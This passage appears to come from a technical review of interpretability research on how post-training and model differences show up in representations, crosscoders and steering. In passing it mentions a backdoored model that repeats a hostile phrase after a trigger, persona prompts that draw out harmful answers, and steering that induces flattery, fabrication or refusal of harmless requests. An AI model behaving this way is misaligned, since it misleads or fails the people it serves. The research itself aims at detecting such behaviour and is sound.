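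A change of readout leaves the hidden states identical, so researchers can detect it only by feeding the same states into the rest of both models. In a deep model, whether a change counts as a change of readout also depends on the layer being examined. If fine-tuning makes layer 20 respond differently to the same input from layer 19, the readout changes at layer 19 and the hidden states change at layer 20.

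### Geometry before and after

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. They gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. At each layer, they clustered the hidden states of the last token and measured how well the clusters matched the subjects and how well they matched the answer letters, using an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

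The early layers of Llama 3 8B clustered the questions by subject when the prompt contained five examples, with an index of 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning had little effect on this early clustering but made the late layers cluster by answer letter, with an index of about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for few-shot prompting. The two methods gave more similar results in the late layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

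Doimo and colleagues also measured nearest-neighbour overlap between each fine-tuned model and its base model. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral, it fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 around the middle of the network. An overlap of 0.3 is far above chance for so many questions, but it means many of the closest neighbours had changed. The task probably exaggerates the change in late layers, because the last token only has to predict one of four letters, a much smaller set of answers than in chat training.

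Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed one model, Tülu 3.1 8B, through all three stages. They measured the effective rank of its final hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions the model uses:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th main direction. For the two-number model, with shares of 80% and 20%, the result is 1.65; with equal shares it would be 2.

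| Stage | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Rises throughout |
| Preference training (DPO) | Rises throughout |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Falls throughout |

DPO and reinforcement learning both leave most weights unchanged, but they move the effective rank in opposite directions, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how the space changes. Effective rank measures how widely variance spreads, but not which concepts lie along which directions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and the sequence comes from a single training recipe.

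### Emotion concepts in base and tuned models

Emotions allow a more specific comparison, because researchers can check how a model arranges them against human ratings. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied their method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes.

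For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the hidden states for 1,200 short stories that depicted it and subtracted the average over all the stories. He then removed the directions that dominated emotionally neutral dialogues. In all six models, the main direction of variation ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant (valence). The second was related to how calm or agitated an emotion is (arousal). The table gives the correlations with human ratings of 45 emotions, at a layer two thirds of the way through the network.

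| Gemma 2 | Valence: base | Valence: tuned | Arousal: base | Arousal: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9 billion | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27 billion | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

The tuned models matched human ratings slightly better on valence and slightly worse on arousal at every model size. Both average differences were smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had decided in advance to count. The changes were larger towards the end of the network, although at 27 billion parameters this late rise depended on the final layer. Some emotions also moved much more than others, which an average can hide.

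The similarities between emotions agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99) in nine comparisons between models. At most three of these can pair a base model with its own tuned version, so models of different sizes must have agreed just as closely. Averaging over the same 1,200 stories for every model may therefore make the measure too coarse to detect most effects of fine-tuning.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports larger changes, using a score for how clearly hidden states separate by emotion. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results could be compatible with Hollowell's if fine-tuning changes how widely individual texts scatter around each emotion's average but leaves the averages in place. All four scores are low, so the emotions overlap heavily in every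 case.

Hollowell's method also can't detect a uniform change in activation. If a tuned model represented every story as slightly calmer, subtracting the average over all stories would remove the difference. A uniform change, or a change in readout, could explain why models with similar emotion geometry express emotions differently. Hollowell's earlier study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), cites evidence that base Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models are about equally prone to express distress, while instruction-tuned Gemma is more prone to it. If that holds up, at least one difference in emphasis between model families comes from post-training rather than pretraining data.

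### The Assistant axis

A chat model usually answers as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters, such as a pirate or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this default character lies among the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters and asked every character the same 240 questions. They averaged the hidden states over each character's answers to get a vector for that character, then looked for the main directions of variation among these vectors.

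The first direction was similar in all three models, with the characters' scores correlating above 0.92 between any two. It ran from characters such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants to ones such as bards and ghosts. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama (a correlation of 0.89), where it ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers. Gemma's second direction ran from informal to systematic characters and correlated with the other two at less than 0.61. The third direction differed more between the models.

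The default assistant lay near the extreme of the first direction in all three models, but towards the middle of the other directions. Post-training by three different developers therefore seems to have placed a similar character in a similar position. The match isn't complete, since Gemma's assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic and diplomatic.

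Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the step from the average character to the default assistant:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{characters}}$$

Steering away from the assistant along this axis made Qwen likely to claim to be human, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. The same steering can therefore bring out different concepts in different models, even along an axis they largely share.

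A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. It stayed near the assistant during coding and writing, but moved away when users described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The researchers then set a minimum value $\tau$ for the position along $v$ and corrected any hidden state that fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)$$

In Qwen and Llama, this correction reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a dangerous character by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The correction changes only how strongly the model activates a fixed direction. It doesn't move any concepts or change the later layers, so activation alone can have a large effect on what a model writes.

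### Fewer differences between simulated people

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training narrows the range of a model's associations. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. Only one model in each pair had received preference training from human or AI feedback. To simulate different people, they raised the randomness of token choice or put different texts before the question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job.

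In the first task, each simulated person gave two colours for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". For each person, the researchers measured the difference between the two answers (internal variability) and the typical difference between answers from different people (population variability). Diversity for a word is the average over $S$ people of the gap between the two:

$$d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt2}$$

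If one person's answers differ from each other by 10 units of perceived colour and different people's answers differ by 30, then $d$, the person's contribution, is about 14. If all the simulated people draw from the same set of associations, the two differences are about equal and $d$ is near zero, however varied the answers look.

The average human score was 15.82, and no model reached it. Preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 on average, which is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human value. Only three complete pairs remain because Llama and Tulu gave too many invalid answers. In the Gemma pair, preference training did not lower diversity when the researchers varied randomness.

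The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population had more than one version of each concept. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by 0.079 in the models, a larger effect relative to the human values than in the first task. The Gemma pair was again an exception. Most models also showed no more diversity for politicians than for animals, and Murthy and colleagues speculate that preference training may particularly target political concepts.

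These results concern the spread of associations, so they don't show that preference training made any particular concept more salient. They also come only from outputs, and a model's hidden states may still encode many colour associations for "optimism" even if its outputs include only a few.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning on one kind of text changes weights that the model also uses for other texts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the two-number model on the single sentence "The kitten slept", and only the output vector of "slept" can change. By the formula for a gradient step, it moves in the direction of the hidden state of "The kitten", (−1, 2). A move from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.4) has these effects:

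| Text so far | "slept" before | "slept" after |
|---|---|---|
| The kitten | 11.7% | 26.5% |
| The puppy | 11.7% | 19.5% |
| The cat | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| The dog | 11.7% | 4.7% |

The training sentence did not mention puppies or adult animals, but the probability changed for all of them. The size and sign of each side effect depend on the inner product between the two hidden states. Geometry can therefore influence which concepts a model emphasises after fine-tuning. Two models that place puppies differently relative to kittens would respond differently to the same training. Subliminal learning similarly depends on whether the teacher and student start from the same weights.

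*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared the perplexity of base and chat models on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose from 9.9 to 13.9 after chat training in Llama 2 7B, and from 9.8 to 12.8 after preference training in OLMo 2 7B. Moving from a 7B to a 13B base model lowered it by only about 1. The chat models predicted some kinds of dialogue better, but training aimed at conversation had evidently also changed word probabilities in many other kinds of text.

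The extent of these side effects also depends on the base model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations and tested them on a different set of instructions. Later checkpoints learned the conversations better, but their error on the other instructions increased.

### Does post-training only select?

Post-training might only make some of the base model's existing emphases more common, without adding new ones. In its weakest form, this claim is true by definition, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model can produce any answer its chat version can, even if only once in a trillion attempts. A meaningful version of the claim needs a limit on the number of attempts, or evidence from inside the model.

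Mathematics provides a test with such a limit. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve about 15% of them within 16 attempts and 92% within 256. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest would solve 50% in both cases, so it would lead at 16 attempts and trail at 256. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal on competition problems. After reinforcement learning, Tülu did better than its earlier version with 16 attempts but worse with 256. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selected among solutions the model could already produce, making some more frequent and others rarer. The comparison can't show what the earlier instruction tuning and preference training did.

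Some of the evidence on character also supports selection. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions in the base version of Gemma 2 were nearly identical to those in the chat version. They fed the chat model's answers to the base model to find these directions, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text. Their steering experiment avoids this problem. They took the Assistant axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the hidden states of the base versions, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often and religious purposes less often, so the direction already had a related meaning before post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise changed their base model's preferences by steering it along emotion directions.

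The same experiment suggests that fine-tuning does more than select among existing concepts. In the base models, the axis mainly brought out helpful humans, whereas in chat models it also represents being an AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training added this association. Base models were presumably trained on text about AI systems too, so they may already have had concepts of both helpfulness and being an AI. Post-training would then have added the link between them, which makes the model more likely to identify as an AI whenever it is being helpful.

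The changes in emotion geometry in the Llama model are also hard to explain by selection alone, because selection would change the activations but not the arrangement of concepts. Murthy and colleagues' results don't distinguish the two readings, since a narrower range of answers could come from selecting existing associations or from changing them. For a stricter test, researchers could shift a base model's hidden states by the average difference between the base and chat models, then compare the two models' emphasis on many concepts. Any remaining difference would have to come from moved concepts, altered readout, or features that only the chat model has. Researchers can look for such features with crosscoders.

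## Concepts represented in one model and not in another

A chat model may represent a concept that its base model lacks, and two models from different developers may each represent concepts that the other does not. Researchers can find such concepts by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, but they then have to match tens of thousands of features across the two models. A crosscoder avoids this step because it is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, so every feature in its dictionary has one vector for each model.

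### How a crosscoder pairs features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced sparse crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Much of their work followed features through the layers of a single model. They called their comparison of two models very preliminary, and they did not understand many of the features it produced.

The researcher runs the same text through models A and B and records a pair of hidden states, $h^A$ and $h^B$, for each token. Two encoders turn the pair into a single list of strengths:

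$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^A h^A + W^B h^B + b\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ has one strength, $f_i$, which applies to both models. Two decoders then rebuild the hidden states from these strengths, each with its own set of vectors:

$$h^A \approx b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad h^B \approx b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Training minimises the squared error in both models plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero:

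$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

The relative decoder norm shows how a feature divides between the models:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

It is 0.5 for a feature with equally long vectors in both models, 1 for a feature that only model A uses, and 0 for one that only model B uses. Here is a dictionary of three features for a model with two coordinates and a model with three:

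| Feature | Vector in A | Vector in B | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Legal advice | (0, 2) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.8 |
| Refusal | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

If we leave out the constant offsets, a token with feature strengths of 1, 2 and 0 has its hidden states rebuilt by the crosscoder as (2, 4) in model A and (0, 2, 1) in model B. A feature's two vectors can have different numbers of dimensions and different directions. The crosscoder pairs them because they are active on the same texts, even if they affect the output differently.

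The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models. A feature with lengths 1 and 0.1 has a penalty of 1.1 times its strength, whereas treating the two vectors as one long vector would make it only 1.005 times. Even a small vector in the second model therefore adds noticeably to the penalty, which encourages features exclusive to one model but also makes some features look exclusive when they are not.

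### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to a chat model.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the crosscoder's penalty reduces one model's vector for a concept to zero, even though that model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the crosscoder represents a concept of strength $c$ with a vector of length $w$, the error plus penalty is $(c-w)^2+\lambda w$. This is smallest at $w=c-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda=0.8$, the chat model's vector has length 0.6 and the base model's has length 0. The relative norm is then 1 for the chat model, although the base model represents the concept at almost a third of the chat model's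 strength.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models represent into two features, one for each model. Suppose each model represents the concept with a vector of length 1. Whenever the concept is active, one shared feature adds 2 to the penalty, and two separate features together add the same amount, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one apparently exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model, whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

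To detect such cases, they measured how well a supposedly exclusive feature explains the base model's hidden states. They looked for the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that fits those states best, did the same for the chat model, and took the ratio:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

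In the shrinkage example, the ratio $\nu$ is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength in the base model. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues also computed the ratio separately for the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder reconstructed, to detect decoupling, and for the part it missed, to detect shrinkage.

They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per text. BatchTopK therefore doesn't shrink weak vectors to zero, and storing a concept twice uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features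 this crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features affect what the chat model writes. They added features to the base model's hidden states, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own (by KL divergence). Near the start of an answer, using everything the crosscoder had learned closed 78% of the gap. Among the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so relative norm did not show which features mattered more.

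The crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the two models. Over whole answers, it closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat model's hidden states that it could not reconstruct closed slightly more. A concept's absence from the crosscoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Many of the chat-specific features were easy to interpret. Some responded to particular reasons for refusing a request, and one responded to false statements by the user. Another responded to questions about personal experience, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

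About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so the features a crosscoder finds can depend on how researchers format the text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper* describes a comparison that used plain speaker labels because the official markers often broke the base model. The researchers suspected that some chat-specific features might respond more often to the official markers, so their crosscoder could have missed those features.

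Even a feature that passes every test may not be new, because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that has become active on different texts. It is therefore unclear whether post-training adds concepts or mostly selects among existing ones.

### Why shared features crowd out exclusive ones

The length penalty makes some shared features look exclusive, while the limited size of the dictionary makes a crosscoder miss features that really are exclusive. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute these misses to competition for space. Suppose storing a feature found in only one model reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. Storing a feature found in both models then reduces the error by 6 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net gain of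 4. When there is room for only one more feature, training favours the shared one.

An exclusive feature can compete for space in the dictionary by being active more often, which usually means combining several concepts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but it disappeared with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. Dictionaries for real models are probably far too small to hold every concept, so this competition is hard to avoid.

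They also found almost the same number of exclusive features in both models, often for similar contexts such as chatbot conversations. This may be because, as the artificial data suggested, the crosscoder can store a shared feature twice, once for each model, when it is often active in one and not the other. An exclusive feature can then reflect a small difference in when two models use a concept they share.

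To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower penalty so that they could be active often. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. In a comparison between a normal model and one trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive features related to that behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has three sets of features: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. It rebuilds A's hidden states from $I_A$ and $I_S$ only, and B's from $I_B$ and $I_S$ only:

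$$h^A \approx b^A + \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad h^B \approx b^B + \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

Errors in reconstructing B therefore do not affect the features in $I_A$, which no longer compete with shared features for space. Of the 131,072 features in the main version, 6,554 are exclusive to each model and the remaining 117,964 are shared.

The relative norm of a reserved feature is always exactly 0 or 1, so it is no longer evidence that the feature's concept is exclusive to one model. Training tends to use all 6,554 features reserved for each model, however many exclusive concepts that model has. If it has only 100, the rest of its reserved features will go to concepts that the other model represents too.

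### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each of two artificial models had 51 concepts that the other lacked, and they shared the rest. They applied a random linear map and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of vectors and counted a concept as found if some feature's cosine similarity with it was above 0.8.

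The dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which supports the explanation based on competition. Reserving space for exclusive concepts shortened the delay.

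The improvement usually came with more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved set or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety checks, since people can filter out false alarms later but can't investigate a feature they never saw. That is reasonable for listing features to investigate, but the false positives would make the list a poor basis for counting how many concepts one model has and another lacks.

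The artificial data also suit the method unusually well, because every concept is a single direction and a linear map relates the shared parts of the two spaces. Real models might not meet either condition, so false positives may well be more common in practice.

### Comparing Llama with Qwen and GPT-OSS with DeepSeek

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of hidden states from layers near the middle of the models, using equal amounts of web text and chat conversations. All the crosscoders used BatchTopK.

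The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers had to decide which hidden states to pair. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their program extends the shorter piece until the text matches. It then pairs the state at "1989" with the state at "9", the last token of the matching stretch. This method aligned 992 of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for the other pair. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

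So few failures probably didn't produce many false features, but the tokenizers still have an effect even when the alignment is correct. A feature that identifies the single token "1989" has no exact counterpart in a model that never receives that token. A crosscoder might reasonably classify the feature as exclusive, although both models can represent the year.

The researchers had a chat model, Claude Opus 4.1, describe each feature from the texts on which it was most active and flag those that might matter for safety. They then steered each model with the promising features, several of which had clear effects:

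| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Answers repeat official positions | Answers discuss sensitive events more openly |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Answers assert American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | The model refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | The model attempts to reproduce protected works |
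| GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | The model says it is ChatGPT | Not described here |
| DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Answers repeat official positions | Answers become less censored |

Subtracting the copyright feature made the answers much less coherent and did not give access to the protected works. In most cases the model made up the text. Qwen also had separate features for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Adding any of these made Qwen bring up the official position when asked "What's on your mind?"

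Claude Opus 4.1 rated the effect of the two main political features, using 30 prompts for each. Both features had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other. They were also specific to their countries. With enough steering, Llama answered requests to describe Italy or India by praising the United States. The result for DeepSeek is not fully independent of the result for Qwen, because DeepSeek built its model on the Qwen3-8B base model.

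Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research, but the copyright feature was new to them. That feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal differences nobody thought to look for.

### What the exclusivity score measures

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models, as in model stitching. They used it to convert a feature's vector from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector and collected answers to three open prompts at several steering strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

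Five hundred features of each type were sampled from the Llama–Qwen comparison, and those that were active, interpretable and had a clear effect when steered were kept. Scores for the dedicated-feature crosscoder's exclusive features were concentrated at 5, while scores for the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features had two peaks, with many more at 1. Shared features had nearly the same distribution in both designs, so reserving space for exclusive features seems to have changed only those features.

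A high score can also mean that the map failed. One Llama feature with a score of 5 made the model talk about floating islands, but the converted vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its answers broke down. This is weak evidence that Qwen can't represent floating islands. A random sample of other features with a score of 5 included hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and dowries in Qwen. Both models very probably represent all of these.

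The map may be especially poor for rare concepts because they contribute little variance. If reserved features tend to be rarer than shared ones, that alone would raise their scores.

The reserved features as a whole give further reason for doubt. In the main Llama–Qwen run, 5,129 of Qwen's reserved features and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, mostly features for general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many of these subjects appeared in both models' reserved sets, and both models refused harmful requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features labelled exclusive don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour.

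The political features give better reason to believe that the models differ. The researchers found no counterpart to either one in the other model's reserved set, and steering the features changed behaviour as expected. Without such results, an exclusive label is only a reason to investigate a feature.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

A feature might also be missing from one model's dictionary because of the random seed used to train the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. Dictionaries that kept a fixed number of the strongest features varied more across seeds than those trained with a penalty on feature strength. BatchTopK, which reduces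 false exclusivity in crosscoders, belongs to the first type, so it may also make the dictionary less repeatable.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders varied too. They trained five dedicated-feature crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three of them with the same settings but different seeds:

| Feature | Found in how many of five runs | Found by the standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 5 | Yes |
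| American exceptionalism | 4 | No |
| Chinese lending | 3 | No |
| Hong Kong | 2 | No |
| Taiwan | 2 | No |
| South China Sea | 1 | No |

The other two runs reserved only 1% or 3% of the dictionary for each model, so they had less room for narrow features. But the results also differed among the three runs with equal space. One found Taiwan and Hong Kong, another only Taiwan, and the third only Hong Kong. The models were the same each time, so these differences come from the crosscoder.

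The list of features can change while the underlying structure stays the same. Suppose a model represents two related subjects in a plane. One dictionary might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with its best match in the other dictionary, yet both dictionaries span the same plane.

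Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that this happens in real dictionaries. They estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in a new training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden states and predict the next token. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across runs. Two dictionaries can therefore contain different individual features and still capture most of the same information the model uses.

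A better control is to check whether a Llama feature with no good match in Qwen has one in a second dictionary trained on Llama. If it doesn't, the missing match in Qwen is only weak evidence that the models differ. Wang and colleagues used this control when comparing Pythia and Mamba, and found that most of the apparent mismatch came from the dictionaries.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that shared features can carry behaviour from one model to another. They took directions for flattery, malice and making up facts from Llama, without using the crosscoder. For each direction $v^A$, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to it and averaged their Qwen vectors, weighted by cosine:

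$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i \cos(d_i^A, v^A)\, d_i^B}{\sum_i \cos(d_i^A, v^A)}$$

After rescaling, the new directions had similar effects in Qwen. For example, the direction for making up facts led both models to invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the original directions, so each behaviour depended on a combination of features. The evidence consists only of example answers, but it suggests that the two models share much of what is needed to represent these behaviours.

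### Lacking a concept, representing it weakly and using it differently

When a feature seems exclusive to one model, the models may differ in any of several ways. Three altered copies of the two-number model show how to tell these differences apart. The relative norms are those an ideal crosscoder would give when comparing the original with each copy.

| Difference | Change in the copy | Relative norm | Can a probe find the concept in the copy's hidden states? | Effect of steering the copy |
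|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species is missing | Species coordinate set to zero | 1 | No | None |
| Species is weak | Species coordinate divided by four, output vectors multiplied by four | 0.8 | Yes | Same as in the original, with a push a quarter as long |
| Youth has another use | Output vector of "slept" moved to (0, 1) | 0.5 | Yes | Changes the probability of "slept", unlike in the original |

The copy with the weak species coordinate gives exactly the same probabilities as the original, so a weakly represented concept can affect the output just as much. When a model uses youth differently, its hidden states don't change. A crosscoder would classify youth as fully shared, although it has no effect on the output in one model and a large effect in the other. Crosscoders can therefore report concepts as missing when they are present, and can miss differences in how models use a concept.

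Qwen's feature for Communist Party alignment may reflect a difference in how the models use a concept rather than in whether they represent it. Claude described the feature as responding to human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Llama presumably represents these subjects too, but steering the feature changes the position Qwen takes on them. Jiralerspong and Bricken accordingly claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, not that it lacks the concept.

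Researchers could test whether Llama lacks a feature found in Qwen by training a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict where Qwen's feature is active. If the probe failed at every layer, Llama might lack a comparable representation. If it succeeded, they could steer Llama along the direction it found. If steering changed what Llama wrote about but not the position it took, that would mean both models represent the subject but only Qwen connects it to the official line.

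## What different models emphasise

A feature can seem to exist in only one model and still have no effect on that model's answers, so evidence about emphasis has to come from what models write. Researchers have compared models by letting them write about anything, asking for the first word a cue suggests, asking for summaries of limited length, and asking for descriptions of public figures. Differences between models are large in some of these tests and hard to find in others.

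### Subjects that come up unprompted

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models 36 short prompts that suggest no subject (for example, "Let's break this down.", "Shall we explore something?" and "Actually,"). Six of the prompts contained only punctuation. The models came from the GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open models), DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts.

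Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the fixed text and turn markers that a chat system normally puts around a user's message. Without it, a model simply continues the prompt. In 6.8% of the texts, the model ended up repeating one phrase, and the researchers cut those texts off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B then gave each text a category, such as mathematics, and a narrower subcategory, such as topology. The researchers dropped the 3.8% of texts that got no usable label.

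| Share of texts | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming or mathematics | 51.7% | 19.9% | 22.7% | Less than 19.9% |
| Religion | Less than 0.05% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Advanced or expert level, among programming texts | 68.2% | 56.4% | 35.7% | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. The model families also differed within a subject. In programming, GPT-OSS mostly wrote about designing algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a much older language. The texts also differed in difficulty, but the gaps were smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts than when Claude 4.5 Opus did.

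GPT-OSS-120B labelled texts from its own model family, which could have biased the labels. Kwon and Zou therefore had Gemini and Claude relabel 32,768 of the texts. Any two labellers chose the same category for 72 to 75% of texts, and many of the disagreements were between related subjects such as medicine and biology. Each of the three labellers classified more than half of GPT-OSS's texts as programming or mathematics.

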